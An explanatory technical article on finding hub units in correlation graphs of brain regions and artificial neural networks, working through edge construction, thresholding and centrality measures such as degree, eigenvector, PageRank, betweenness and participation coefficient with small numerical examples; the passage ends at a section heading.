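# Centrality measures for finding hub units in correlation graphs of neural networks

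## From activations to a graph, and what "hub" can mean

A graph consists of nodes joined by edges, and a centrality measure scores each node by its position in the graph. Neuroscientists and, more recently, researchers who study artificial neural networks use these scores to look for "hubs". They record the activity of many units at once, link those whose activity rises and falls together, and rank all the units by centrality. A unit can be a brain region, a single cell, an artificial neuron, or a feature, which is a direction in a model's internal activations that researchers take to represent one concept.

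The method is popular partly because it needs only recordings. Masuda, Boyd and colleagues (2023), in *Introduction to correlation networks*, reviewed the same practice in psychology, genetics, finance, climate science and neuroscience. They regard its validity as an open question, mainly because there is no obvious best way to turn correlations into edges.

### The activation table

The starting point is a table with one row for each of N units and one column for each of L measurement occasions. In functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks blood oxygen as a stand-in for neural activity, the columns are time points. For a language model, they are often tokens, the words and word fragments the model processes in sequence. For an image classifier, they are images.

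The choice of columns determines what a correlation means. In *Probing Neural Topology of Large Language Models*, Zheng, Yuan and colleagues (2026) treat each coordinate of one layer's hidden state (the list of numbers the layer produces at every token) as a unit. They build a separate graph for each text of 256 to 1,024 tokens, so two coordinates correlate if they rise and fall together over the passage. In *Extracting knowledge from Deep Neural Networks through graph analysis*, Horta, Tiddi and colleagues (2021) fed whole test sets of images to classifiers and recorded one value per unit per image. This gives one graph per dataset, in which two units correlate if they respond to the same images. Brain researchers often compute one matrix per person and average afterwards, as in *Frontoparietal Hub Connectivity Integrates Information from Multiple Sources*, which covers 400 regions.

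These procedures can give different results on the same data. Two coordinates might be uncorrelated within every text but strongly correlated over a pooled collection, because both have high values in legal prose and low values in recipes.

Researchers also have to choose which units to include as rows. Zheng and colleagues stay within one layer. Horta and colleagues put the units of all layers into one graph, together with the output classes, which are the only nodes a human can readily interpret. A convolutional filter produces a value for every patch of the image, so they averaged these values into a single number, and they acknowledge that this loses spatial information.

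N units make N(N−1)/2 pairs, so a layer with 5,120 coordinates (the width of the largest model that Zheng and colleagues examined) has about 13 million correlations to estimate, from at most 1,024 tokens. Masuda and colleagues warn that such estimates are unreliable unless the number of samples, L, is much larger than N. Zheng and colleagues averaged over a whole dataset before picking hubs in two of their smaller models. This should reduce the noise, but it cannot remove an error that all the texts share.

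### From correlations to edges

The usual measure of association is the Pearson correlation. For units i and j, with x̄ for a unit's mean over all columns, it is

$$r_{ij} = \frac{\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}(x_{i\ell}-\bar{x}_i)(x_{j\ell}-\bar{x}_j)}{\sqrt{\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}(x_{i\ell}-\bar{x}_i)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}(x_{j\ell}-\bar{x}_j)^2}}$$

The numerator grows when the two units rise above and fall below their own averages in the same columns. The denominator adjusts for how much each unit fluctuates, which keeps the result between −1 and 1 and prevents units with large swings from dominating. The formula subtracts each unit's mean, so a unit's average level doesn't affect its correlations. A constant unit's correlations are undefined. Horta and colleagues used Spearman's version, which replaces each value with its rank, because they did not expect linear relationships between neurons.

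Take an invented table of three units over five time points:

| Unit | t1 | t2 | t3 | t4 | t5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| C | 5 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 2 |

The formula gives 0.8 for A and B, −0.8 for A and C, and −0.3 for B and C. To get a graph, make each unit a node and each correlation the weight of an edge. The result is a correlation graph; Horta and colleagues call theirs, built from an artificial network, a co-activation graph. At this stage every pair has an edge. Most researchers then do something about the negative values and the small ones, and even with three nodes the ranking depends on what they do:

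| Rule for building and scoring the graph | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep correlations above 0.5, count edges | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Keep absolute correlations above 0.5, count edges | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Keep all absolute correlations, sum weights | 1.6 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Keep all signed correlations, sum weights | 0 | 0.5 | −1.1 |

Unit A is the hub under two of these rules, ties with B under another, and comes second under the last because its two strong correlations cancel.

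According to Masuda and colleagues, taking absolute values and dropping negative edges are both common, and both lose information. People do this largely because most graph methods assume positive weights. Negative edges are also hard to interpret. In fMRI, for example, a negative correlation between two brain regions does not show that one inhibits the other.

Researchers drop correlations below a chosen threshold from the graph. Some keep the weights of the remaining edges, and others set them all to 1. Masuda and colleagues find no consensus on how to choose the threshold, although results are often sensitive to it. Horta and colleagues chose 0.3 by trial, looking for a value that kept clear positive correlations without breaking the graph into pieces. Their largest network had 4,012 nodes and kept 184,144 edges, or roughly 2% of all pairs. They list the threshold among their limitations,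 as a source of bias in the centrality results.

An alternative is to keep a fixed share of the strongest edges. Zheng and colleagues kept as few as 1%, while the frontoparietal study averaged its scores over densities from 1% to 15%. A fixed share makes graphs from different people equally dense, but it includes weak and possibly spurious edges when a person's correlations are low overall. Keeping every edge avoids choosing a cutoff, but it means adding up thousands of values close to zero.

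No threshold can reliably separate direct relationships from indirect ones. In an example from Masuda and colleagues, units i and j do not interact, but both interact with k. The correlations are 0.7 for i and k, 0.6 for j and k, and 0.4 for i and j, so a threshold of 0.5 removes the indirect edge and keeps the two real ones. In another trio with the same arrangement, the correlations are 0.3 and 0.4 for the real interactions and 0.2 for the indirect one, so the same threshold removes all three edges. Partial correlation addresses the problem directly by measuring the correlation that remains between two units when the others are held constant. However, it needs more data, because the standard calculation fails when the table has fewer columns than rows.

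### Counting co-occurrence when features are sparse

Sparse autoencoders are auxiliary networks that represent a model's activations as a long list of features, nearly all of them inactive at any given token. With such data, researchers often count how often two features are active together instead of computing their correlation. Masuda and colleagues describe this kind of count as an unnormalised variant of correlation.

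Winnicki, Gnanasekaran and Darve (2026), in *Domain-Filtered Knowledge Graphs from Sparse Autoencoder Features*, did this for a language model's features on a biology textbook. They count a feature as present in a sentence if its strongest activation on any token exceeds a threshold specific to that feature. Let C_ab be the number of sentences that contain both feature a and feature b, and C_aa the number that contain a. The edge weight is then the Jaccard index,

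$$J_{ab} = \frac{C_{ab}}{C_{aa}+C_{bb}-C_{ab}}$$

which is the share of sentences with at least one of the two features that have both.

The normalisation strongly affects which features look like hubs. Suppose feature a appears in 40 sentences and feature b in 50, and they appear together in 30. Their Jaccard index is 0.5. A punctuation feature that appears in 1,000 sentences, including all 40 of a's, shares more sentences with a than b does (40 against 30), but its index with a is only 0.04. If hubs were ranked on raw counts, the top of the ranking would fill up with features that are active all the time. Winnicki and colleagues also filter out generic features before they build any graph. They then keep only the strongest neighbours of each node, so a feature gains extra edges mainly by being among the strongest neighbours of many others. Unlike a correlation, the index is never negative,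 so it is 0 both for two features that systematically exclude each other and for two rare features that just happen never to appear together.

### Wiring and correlated activity

A correlation edge means that two units vary together, not that a synapse or a weight connects them. Neuroscientists call the anatomy structural connectivity, the correlation functional connectivity, and the directed influence of one region on another effective connectivity. The same anatomy supports many states of activity, so, as Masuda and colleagues point out, we should not expect functional and structural edges to match one to one. In artificial networks the mismatch can be complete. Units in the same layer of a feedforward network share input from earlier layers but have no weights between them, so no edge in a within-layer graph corresponds to a direct connection.

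Correlation graphs also tend to be much denser than the influences that produce them. *On nodes and modes in resting state fMRI* compares a matrix of directed influences between brain regions with the correlation matrix they would generate if neural activity were observed without noise. The influences are sparse, with a few strong ones, but in the correlation matrix the gaps fill in and nearly all the weak connections become strong. In a simulated three-region example from *Spectral dynamic causal modeling*, the strength of a single directed link affects all three pairwise correlations. Some of a unit's edges in a correlation graph can therefore result from links between other units.

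This matters more because much of the vocabulary comes from the study of physical wiring rather than correlations. *Identification and Classification of Hubs in Brain Networks* (Sporns, Honey and Kötter, 2007) analyses the cortex of the macaque and the cat, using published studies that traced fibres between regions. The macaque graph has 47 regions and 505 connections. A path in such a graph is a sequence of edges that leads from one node to another. A signal could physically take that route, and the path's length is its number of edges.

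By then, several groups were already computing similar indices from brain recordings, as Sporns et al. mention. They kept the same terms, but an edge was now a statistical association. Horta et al. and Zheng et al. cite these brain graphs as their model. A separate problem is whether a path still means anything when the edges are correlations, which affects every measure that relies on shortest paths.

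### Three claims in one word

*Evidence for hubs in human functional brain networks* (Power, Schlaggar and colleagues, 2013) describes hubs as nodes that integrate and distribute information in powerful ways because of the number and positioning of their contacts. This description fairly summarizes how people in the field use the word, but it combines three claims that need different evidence.

A unit's number of contacts is how many other units it correlates with. Anyone with the correlation matrix can check this by counting the node's edges or adding up their weights. Power and colleagues themselves later disputed hub claims based on such counts in brain recordings.

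A unit is a hub by position if it sits between groups. Identifying such hubs requires dividing the graph into modules, groups of nodes with stronger links to one another than to the rest. *Organizing principles of whole-brain functional connectivity in zebrafish larvae* defines hubs this way, as nodes whose connections cross module boundaries. The units with the most edges are not always hubs in this sense. A unit in a module of 100 near-duplicates has 99 strong edges and may have no link to anything outside, while a unit with two edges into each of five modules has only ten. Sporns and colleagues therefore divided their high-degree regions into provincial hubs, which mostly link nodes within one module, and connector hubs, which link modules to each other.

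"Hub" can also mean a unit that can integrate and distribute information, which implies that the system depends on it. The correlation matrix cannot establish this dependence. If an artificial neuron receives a copy of a signal common to the whole layer but its outgoing weights are all zero, it correlates with the rest of the layer even though removing it changes nothing. Removing a neuron that holds a steady high value could severely damage the output if later layers rely on that value, but Pearson correlation does not capture this reliance.

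Researchers easily move from describing correlation to claiming dependence, sometimes within one sentence. *Naturalistic spatial education engages distinct neural processes for mental rotation, cognitive load*, a brain-imaging study of spatial learning, scores each region by summing its positive correlations above a cut-off. It calls the top-scoring regions hubs on the grounds that they show "overall greater influence". A sum of correlations can't show which region influences which, because the correlation of A with B equals the correlation of B with A.

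Showing that a system depends on a unit requires interfering with that unit. In artificial networks the standard method is ablation, which means disabling the unit, usually by setting its activation to zero, and measuring the change in performance. Zheng and colleagues zeroed 1% of the coordinates in a middle layer and compared the damage from high-degree coordinates with the damage from random ones and from the most active ones. Horta and colleagues removed neurons one by one in order of centrality and tracked the accuracy. Comparison with the effects of removing other units is essential because almost any ablation does some harm. The replacement value also matters. If a unit normally stays close to 8, zero is an input that the later layers have never received, so part of the damage may come from the unfamiliar value rather than from the loss of what the unit carried.

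In living brains, the equivalents are lesions and techniques such as magnetic stimulation. Gordon (2018) cites studies of both as evidence that connector hubs are critical.

Ablating a unit is different from deleting its node from the graph, though the two are easy to confuse because papers call the deletion a "lesion" or an "attack". Sporns and colleagues "lesioned" hubs this way and found that removing provincial hubs and removing connector hubs changed a summary statistic of the graph in opposite directions. Joyce, Hayasaka and Laurienti (2013), in *The Human Functional Brain Network Demonstrates Structural and Dynamical Resilience*, "attacked" graphs from five healthy volunteers, partly because they doubted that the most connected nodes are the most critical. Deleting a node leaves all the other correlations unchanged, whereas damaging the brain region itself would change the activity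 of the regions around it, and therefore the correlations used to build the graph.

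## What each centrality measure computes

Two centrality measures can rank the same units in nearly opposite orders, because each captures a different aspect of a unit's position in the graph. In a graph of seven units, for example, units 1, 2 and 3 form a triangle, and so do units 5, 6 and 7. Unit 4 has two edges, one to unit 3 and one to unit 5, so every path between the triangles passes through it.

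In the formulas below, N is the number of units and A is the adjacency matrix. In an unweighted graph, such as the seven-unit graph, the entry A_ij is 1 if units i and j share an edge and 0 if they don't. In a weighted graph, the weight of the edge replaces the 1.

### Degree and strength

Degree is the number of a node's edges, and strength is the sum of their weights:

$$k_i=\sum_{j\neq i}A_{ij},\qquad s_i=\sum_{j\neq i}w_{ij}$$

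Units 3 and 5 have degree 3 and all the others have degree 2. By this measure nothing distinguishes unit 4 from unit 1.

In a correlation graph the weights can be negative, and Masuda, Kojaku and Sano (2018), in *Configuration model for correlation matrices preserving the node strength*, compute strength in three ways: from the signed correlations, from their absolute values, and from the positive ones alone. The signed version has a property that strength lacks in ordinary graphs. To see it, standardise each unit's activity by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation, and call the result z. The correlation of two units is then the average product of their z values over the L columns. Let T be the sum of all N standardised activities in each column. The covariance of unit i with T is

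$$\mathrm{cov}(z_i,T)=\frac{1}{L}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}z_{i\ell}\sum_{j=1}^{N}z_{j\ell}=\sum_{j=1}^{N}r_{ij}=1+s_i$$

The 1 is the unit's correlation with itself. The variance of T is the sum of every entry in the correlation matrix, so

$$\mathrm{corr}(z_i,T)=\frac{1+s_i}{\sqrt{N+\sum_{j}s_j}}$$

The denominator is the same for every unit, so ranking units by signed strength gives the same order as ranking them by their correlation with the summed activity of the whole set.

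Units A, B and C in the invented table earlier had signed strengths of 0, 0.5 and −1.1. The formula turns these into correlations of 0.65, 0.97 and −0.06 with the sum of the standardised columns. Calculating the correlations by hand from the columns gives the same values.

A unit can rank highest by strength without correlating strongly with any other unit. Among 1,000 units, one that correlates at 0.1 with all the others has a strength of 99.9, while one that correlates at 0.9 with 50 others and at 0 with the rest has a strength of 45.

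The identity also matters in brain imaging, where many researchers remove the whole-brain average from each region's signal before computing correlations. Joyce, Laurienti and colleagues (2010) did this with recordings from ten volunteers in *A New Measure of Centrality for Brain Networks*. Regressing out exactly T leaves residuals that add up to zero at every time point, so each row of their covariance matrix also adds up to zero. Signed strength then gives almost no basis for ranking regions, and any remaining differences come from rescaling the residuals. Joyce and colleagues avoided this problem with their degrees because they kept only correlations above a threshold. Removing the average remains controversial, so Yin, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *A graph representation of functional diversity of brain regions*, ran their analysis both with and without it.

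### Eigenvector centrality

Degree treats all neighbours alike. Under eigenvector centrality a node's score is proportional to the sum of its neighbours' scores:

$$e_i=\frac{1}{\lambda}\sum_{j}A_{ij}\,e_j$$

The definition is circular, but a computer can solve it by giving every unit a score of 1, replacing each score with the sum of the neighbours' scores, rescaling, and repeating until the proportions settle. The result is the eigenvector of A that belongs to its largest eigenvalue, λ. In the seven-unit graph, units 3 and 5 score highest. If their score is 1, unit 4 has 0.85 and the remaining four have 0.74. Unit 4 outscores unit 1, which has the same degree, because both of unit 4's neighbours have high degree.

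If the matrix holds signed correlations, the same calculation is the first step of principal component analysis. That technique finds weights w, with squares that sum to 1, for which the weighted sum of the standardised activities varies as much as possible. The variance of the weighted sum is

$$\mathrm{var}\Big(\sum_i w_i z_i\Big)=\sum_{i}\sum_{j}w_i\,w_j\,r_{ij}$$

Maximising this variance under the constraint on the squared weights gives Rw = λw, where R is the correlation matrix and λ is the variance achieved. The best weights are therefore the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue, which is the eigenvector centrality of R. Removing the self-correlations doesn't change the eigenvectors, because subtracting 1 from every diagonal entry only lowers each eigenvalue by 1. Multiplying a unit's score by √λ gives its loading, which is its correlation with the first principal component.

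So both measures rank units by their correlation with a common signal. Strength uses the plain sum of the units, and eigenvector centrality uses the weighted sum that captures the most variance, which is the first principal component. The two rankings can differ even with three units. For A, B and C, the eigenvector scores are 0.66, 0.53 and −0.53, which puts A first, whereas signed strength puts B first. This happens because the plain sum adds C, which is negatively correlated with A, while the principal component subtracts C and is almost identical to A.

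Reversing the sign of every score in a solution to the equation gives another solution, and software may return either. If it returns −0.66, −0.53 and 0.53 in the example, sorting them without checking the signs would make C the hub. In a connected graph whose weights are all positive, the leading eigenvector's scores all have the same sign, by a standard theorem. If software returns them all as negative, the researcher can make them positive before sorting. If the signs are mixed, the researcher has to choose which of the two versions to use.

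Strength and eigenvector centrality nearly coincide if one shared influence dominates the data. *Community detection for correlation matrices* (2013) gives a financial example, using 445 US stocks over about 2,500 trading days. The correlation matrix of that many unrelated random series of the same length would have a largest eigenvalue of about 2. The observed one is about 175, or 39% of the total variance, and all the stocks have the same sign in its eigenvector. When a common factor dominates like this, each correlation is roughly the product of the two units' ties to that factor, and both measures rank units by the strength of that tie.

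When no single influence dominates the correlations, eigenvector centrality tends to concentrate on the largest group of correlated units. For example, suppose 100 units all correlate at 0.5 with one another, another 20 all correlate at 0.9, and the two groups are uncorrelated. The leading eigenvalue is 50.5 for the larger group and 18.1 for the smaller one, so every unit in the smaller group scores exactly zero despite its stronger correlations.

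### What absolute values and thresholds change

Neither identity survives most of the usual ways of cleaning up a correlation matrix.

With absolute values, a unit's strength still equals its covariance with a sum, but the sum flips the sign of every unit that correlates negatively with it. The flips generally differ from one unit to the next, so the units no longer share a reference signal. The three-unit table is one exception. Flipping C alone makes all the correlations positive there, so taking absolute values has the same effect as flipping C. But if three units all correlate negatively with one another, no choice of flips makes all their correlations positive.

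Thresholding can produce a matrix that could not be the correlation matrix of any data. After flipping C, the correlations are 0.8 for A and B, 0.8 for A and C, and 0.3 for B and C. A threshold of 0.5 sets the B and C correlation to zero, but two units that both correlate at 0.8 with a third must correlate with each other at 0.28 or more. The entries of the thresholded matrix's leading eigenvector are still valid centrality scores for the remaining graph, but they are no longer loadings on a principal component.

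Thresholding can change the rankings drastically. In the example with 1,000 units, the unit with a correlation of 0.1 to every other unit has the highest signed strength. With a threshold of 0.3, its degree falls to 0, while the unit with 50 strong correlations has a degree of 50. Thresholded degree counts a unit's strong correlations, while signed strength sums all its correlations, so a paper that reports "degree centrality" needs to state which one it computed.

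### PageRank

PageRank, which Google's founders devised for ranking web pages, also passes scores between neighbours, but each node divides its score among them. Gross and Spieker (2025), in *Co-Activation Graph Analysis of Safety-Verified and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies*, applied it to artificial neurons in networks that choose actions in a simulated environment. Their formula is

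$$PR_i=\frac{1-d}{N}+d\sum_{j}\frac{A_{ji}}{D_j}\,PR_j$$

Here D_j is the strength of node j, and d is the damping factor, typically 0.85. The first term gives every node the same small score. The second gives node i a share of each neighbour's score, in proportion to the weight of the edge between them.

Gross and Spieker interpret a high score as a strong correlation with many other influential neurons. In an undirected graph, this slightly overstates how much the neighbours' influence matters. If d were exactly 1, scores proportional to strength would solve the equation, because a node that splits a score of D_j in proportion to its edge weights sends exactly A_ji to node i. At d = 0.85, the scores usually stay close to that solution. The seven-unit graph has degrees that sum to 16, so pure degree would give 0.188 to units 3 and 5 and 0.125 to the rest. PageRank gives 0.183 to units 3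 and 5, 0.127 to units 1, 2, 6 and 7, and 0.125 to unit 4. Unit 4, which joins the two halves, scores slightly lower than the others because each of its neighbours divides its score three ways.

The formula also needs non-negative weights. If a unit's positive and negative correlations nearly cancel, D_j is close to zero and the shares passed from that unit become very large.

### Closeness and betweenness

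The remaining classic measures use paths. The distance d(i, j) is the length of the shortest path between two nodes, and closeness is the reciprocal of a node's total distance to all others:

$$C_C(i)=\frac{1}{\sum_{j}d(i,j)}$$

Unit 4 is one step from units 3 and 5 and two steps from the other four, so its distances add up to 10 and its closeness is 0.1. The distances add up to 11 for each of units 3 and 5, and to 15 for each outer unit. If a threshold breaks the graph into pieces, some distances become infinite and every node's closeness drops to zero, so researchers have to restrict the measure to one piece or modify it.

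Betweenness scores a node by how often it lies on the shortest paths between others. Linton Freeman, a sociologist, published the measure in 1977, and Freeman, Borgatti and White (1991), in *Centrality in valued graphs*, restate it. Let g_jk be the number of shortest paths between nodes j and k, and g_jk(i) the number of these that contain node i. Then

$$C_B(i)=\sum_{\substack{j<k\\ j,k\neq i}}\frac{g_{jk}(i)}{g_{jk}}$$

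If two nodes have four shortest paths between them and three pass through i, that pair adds 0.75 to i's score. In the seven-unit graph, every pair has a single shortest path. Unit 4 lies on the path of each pair with one member in {1, 2, 3} and the other in {5, 6, 7}, so it scores 3 × 3 = 9. Unit 3 lies between units 1 and 2 on one side and units 4 to 7 on the other, so it scores 2 × 4 = 8, and unit 5 also scores 8 by symmetry. The other units score 0 because no shortest path between two other units passes through them.

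The largest possible value is the number of pairs among the other nodes, (N² − 3N + 2)/2, and dividing by it gives a score between 0 and 1. With seven units the maximum is 15, so unit 4 scores 0.6. A node reaches the maximum only at the centre of a star, where it has an edge to every other node and the other nodes have no edges between them. According to *A Graph-theoretic perspective on centrality*, Freeman noted in 1979 that degree, closeness and betweenness all peak there. In more complicated graphs, the three measures can differ on which node is most central.

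Freeman and colleagues point out that the 1977 measure covers only unweighted graphs and assumes that information travels only along shortest paths. Later versions accept weights by treating them as lengths and adding them up along a path. A strong correlation should presumably count as a short length, so researchers have to convert correlations first. Otherwise, the "shortest" paths would run through the weakest relationships. Converting the correlations does not by itself show that a path means anything.

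### Brandes's algorithm

Using the formula directly is slow. A program would first find the shortest paths between all pairs and then, for each of N nodes, add up the shares from roughly N²/2 pairs, so the work grows with the cube of N. In *A Faster Algorithm for Betweenness Centrality*, Brandes (2001) avoids the sum over pairs by taking one starting node s at a time and adding up the shares for all destinations together. He calls this total the dependency of s on node v. The procedure for an unweighted graph is as follows.

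1. Set every node's betweenness to zero and choose a starting node s.
2. Search outwards from s, first to its neighbours, then to theirs, and so on. For each node w, record its distance from s, the number σ(w) of shortest paths that reach it, and its predecessors, meaning the nodes just before it on those paths. The count σ(w) is the sum of the predecessors' counts.
3. Go back through the nodes in reverse order, farthest first, and compute each node's dependency from the nodes directly behind it:

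$$\delta_s(v)=\sum_{w:\,v\in P_s(w)}\frac{\sigma(v)}{\sigma(w)}\,\bigl(1+\delta_s(w)\bigr)$$

4. Add each dependency to that node's betweenness, leaving out s itself. Repeat with every other node as the start, and at the end halve all the scores if the graph is undirected, because the procedure has counted each pair from both ends.

In step 3, P_s(w) is the set of predecessors of w. The 1 stands for the path that ends at w, and δ_s(w) stands for the paths that continue beyond it. The fraction is the share of shortest paths from s to w that pass through v. If s has edges to two nodes and both have an edge to w, two shortest paths reach w. If no shortest paths continue beyond w, each intermediate node receives ½ × (1 + 0) = 0.5.

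Starting from unit 1 of the seven-unit graph, the search reaches units 2 and 3 at distance 1, unit 4 at 2, unit 5 at 3, and units 6 and 7 at 4. On the way back, units 6 and 7 get 0 because no units lie beyond them. Unit 5 gets (1 + 0) + (1 + 0) = 2, unit 4 gets 1 + 2 = 3, and unit 3 gets 1 + 3 = 4. Unit 2 gets 0. Each of the six starting units other than unit 4 adds 3 to unit 4's score, for a total of 18, and half of that is the 9 found above.

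Each starting node requires one pass over the edges in each direction, so the total work is proportional to N × M, where N is the number of nodes and M is the number of edges. On weighted graphs, the search uses Dijkstra's algorithm, which extends the shortest path found so far, and the running time rises to the order of N × M + N² log N. Memory grows with N + M, whereas the older method stored a number for every pair of nodes. Brandes tested the algorithm on a network of 4,259 drug users with 61,693 links, which took 448 seconds and less than 8 megabytes of memory. The largest part of that network that anyone had analysed before had 494 people.

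The time Brandes' algorithm saves depends on the number of edges. The largest co-activation graph of Horta and colleagues needs about 0.74 billion basic steps, compared with 65 billion for an algorithm whose work grows with the cube of N. A layer of 5,120 coordinates needs about 0.67 billion if the graph keeps only the strongest 1% of correlations. Keeping every correlation raises this to 67 billion, half the cube of N. A researcher who keeps every edge to avoid choosing a threshold therefore loses most of the algorithm's advantage, although Brandes measured a clear speed-up on random graphs with densities of up to 90%. *An Adaptive Version of Brandes' Algorithm for Betweenness Centrality* (Bentert, Dittmann and colleagues, 2020) mentions later variants that run considerably faster in practice.

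Computing betweenness for one brain graph of thousands of units rarely takes too long. Joyce and colleagues needed 228 seconds for a graph of 14,323 nodes with an average degree of 27. Computing time becomes a problem when each of many texts needs a separate graph, or when each graph needs hundreds of resampled copies. The searches used to compute betweenness also yield closeness with almost no extra computation.

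### Leverage centrality and how far the measures agree

Joyce and colleagues proposed a measure of their own because they doubted that signals in the brain follow shortest paths. Leverage centrality compares a node's degree with that of each neighbour and averages the results:

$$l_i=\frac{1}{k_i}\sum_{j\in\mathcal{N}_i}\frac{k_i-k_j}{k_i+k_j}$$

The sum runs over the node's neighbours. The score lies between −1 and 1 and is positive if the node tends to have more edges than its neighbours. The measure assumes that a node has more influence over neighbours with few other sources of information. This is plausible if the edges are actual channels, but correlations have no direction.

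In the seven-unit graph, units 3 and 5 have a leverage of 0.2 because all their neighbours have one edge fewer than they do. Unit 4 has the lowest leverage.

| Measure | Units 1, 2, 6, 7 | Units 3, 5 | Unit 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Degree | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Eigenvector (highest = 1) | 0.74 | 1 | 0.85 |
| PageRank | 0.127 | 0.183 | 0.125 |
| Closeness | 0.067 | 0.091 | 0.100 |
| Betweenness | 0 | 8 | 9 |
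| Leverage | −0.1 | 0.2 | −0.2 |

Unit 4 is first on two measures, second on one, and last or joint last on three.

The measures also disagree considerably in real brain graphs. In Joyce and colleagues' study of ten volunteers, the correlation across nodes averaged 0.64 between degree and eigenvector centrality, 0.62 between degree and betweenness, and only 0.20 between betweenness and eigenvector centrality. When they rewired the graphs at random while keeping each node's degree, the correlations rose to 0.99, 0.93 and 0.92. Degree nearly determines the other two measures in such random graphs, so one measure would be enough. The disagreement in the real graphs comes from how the edges are arranged, in particular from high-degree nodes that connect mainly to one another.

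### Modules, provincial hubs and connector hubs

The last two measures need a division of the graph into modules, and researchers usually choose the division that maximises a quantity called modularity:

$$Q=\frac{1}{2m}\sum_{i,j}\left(A_{ij}-\frac{k_ik_j}{2m}\right)\delta(c_i,c_j)$$

Here m is the total weight of the edges, c_i is the module of node i, and δ is 1 for two nodes in the same module and 0 otherwise. The fraction k_i k_j/2m is the edge weight expected between nodes i and j if it depended only on their degrees. Q is high if the modules contain more edge weight than expected.

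By the first identity, on a full signed correlation matrix that includes self-correlations, k_i is the covariance of unit i with the sum T, and 2m is the variance of T. The baseline for a pair is therefore the product of the two units' correlations with T, as *Null Models for Community Detection in Spatially-Embedded, Temporal Networks* (2014) also states in an analysis of dengue fever cases. Two units that both correlate strongly with T need a very high correlation with each other to count as belonging together. *Community detection for correlation matrices* argues that the standard baseline is biased for such data and derives a replacement from the correlations that random series produce. Masuda and colleagues note in their review of correlation networks that researchers have used the replacement on neuronal activity and other data. Different baselines can produce different modules, which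 affects everything that follows.

Within-module degree compares a node with the other members of its module. If κ_i is the number of edges from node i to its own module, the score is

$$z_i=\frac{\kappa_i-\bar{\kappa}}{\sigma_\kappa}$$

where the mean and standard deviation are those of all nodes in the module. The participation coefficient describes how a node's edges spread over all the modules:

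$$P_i=1-\sum_{m}\left(\frac{k_i(m)}{k_i}\right)^2$$

Here k_i(m) is the number of edges from node i to module m. A node with all its edges in its own module scores 0. With M modules, a node whose edges are spread evenly across them scores 1 − 1/M, which is 0.5 for two modules and 0.75 for four, though descriptions of the measure often give this score as 1.

In a common scheme, a node is a hub if its z is at least 2.5, and hubs are then sorted by participation, P. Provincial hubs have a P of 0.3 or less, connector hubs lie between 0.3 and 0.75, and "kinless" hubs, whose edges are spread widely across modules, are above 0.75. Joyce and colleagues found no kinless hubs in their ten graphs, and a graph with four modules or fewer can't contain one. The cut-off for z also excludes every node in a module with fewer than eight nodes, because none of them can be 2.5 standard deviations above the module's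 mean. Joyce and colleagues replaced z with the share of nodes in the module that have at least as many edges within it as the node being tested, and required this share to be at most 1%. This avoids assuming a bell-shaped distribution, but it rules out hubs in any module with fewer than 100 nodes.

The seven-unit graph shows how much depends on the division. Unit 4 could belong with either triangle:

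| Module of unit 4 | Q | P of unit 3 | P of unit 4 | P of unit 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With 1, 2, 3 | 0.37 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.44 |
| With 5, 6, 7 | 0.37 | 0.44 | 0.5 | 0 |
| By itself | 0.35 | 0.44 | 0.5 | 0.44 |
| With 3 and 5 only | 0.13 | 0.44 | 0 | 0.44 |

The first two divisions have the same modularity, so an algorithm has to pick one arbitrarily. Unit 4 scores 0.5 either way, but units 3 and 5, which have identical positions in the graph, swap scores of 0 and 0.44. The tie-break alone determines which of them looks entirely provincial and which looks like a connector. In the last row, unit 4 falls to 0 because both its neighbours are now in its module. That division fits the graph badly, and maximizing modularity would rule it out, but a researcher who imports modules from an anatomical atlas or another dataset could end up with something similar. Yin and colleagues note that the modules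 can change a lot with the density of the graph, although they cite a study in which participation stayed very consistent at densities from 5% to 17%.

Researchers sometimes look for connector hubs with betweenness instead, which doesn't require dividing the graph into modules. It worked poorly in the data of Joyce and colleagues, scoring 0.59 at separating connector hubs from provincial ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Eigenvector centrality scored 0.58, degree 0.77 and leverage 0.81, though with ten people in the sample, few of these differences were statistically significant. Leverage scored 0.99 and degree 0.97 at separating hubs of either kind from other nodes, but this test favored measures built on degree because it defined hubs as the nodes with the most edges in their module.

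Participation also depends on module size. Suppose a unit has two edges to each of two other modules and four within its own. Its participation is 1 − (4² + 2² + 2²)/8² = 0.63. Put it in a larger module, where it has 12 internal edges, and the figure falls to 0.41, even though its links to the outside are exactly the same. Pedersen, Omidvarnia and colleagues (2020), in *Reducing the influence of intramodular connectivity in participation coefficient*, correct for this with randomised graphs:

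$$P_i^{\mathrm{norm}}=1-\sqrt{\frac{1}{2}\sum_{m}\left(\frac{k_i(m)-k_i(m)_{\mathrm{rand}}}{k_i}\right)^2}$$

They rewire the graph 1,000 times, keeping every node's degree and the original modules, and take the median number of edges from node i to each module as k_i(m)_rand. The scale still runs from 0 to 1, but a node now scores 1 if its edges are spread across modules as they would be by chance, which is not an even spread if the modules are unequal.

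When brain graphs of 100 regions from 1,003 adults were divided into a few large modules (3.5 on average), module size explained far less of the variation in the normalised score than in the original one, with a difference of 0.64 in the squared rank correlation. The difference shrank to 0.01 with a setting that favours smaller modules, so the correction matters most for coarse divisions.

A graph of 500 airports gives a more intuitive check, because people already know which airports are major hubs. Eight of the ten airports with the highest original participation were in the Central and South American module, the smallest one. New York, Toronto and Frankfurt were near the top of the normalised ranking, along with Punta Cana. There is no such common knowledge about the brain. Lobule VI of the cerebellum has the highest normalised score, but on the original measure it is below the precuneus,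 a region at the back of the cortex (0.49 against 0.53). To support the new ranking, Pedersen and colleagues report that normalised participation is more closely associated with people's working memory than original participation is, which is indirect evidence about any single region.

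## When shortest paths in a correlation graph carry no meaning

Betweenness counts how often a unit lies on the shortest paths between others, so it is informative only where shortest paths matter. Bockholt and Zweig (2021), in *A systematic evaluation of assumptions in centrality measures by empirical flow data*, quote Freeman's own 1977 warning to this effect. He thought the measure was natural for communication networks, where a person in the middle may control what others hear. This interpretation requires that something travels along the edges, that it takes the shortest route, and that the edge lengths on that route add up to a meaningful total, none of which a correlation graph guarantees.

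### What kind of traffic would fit

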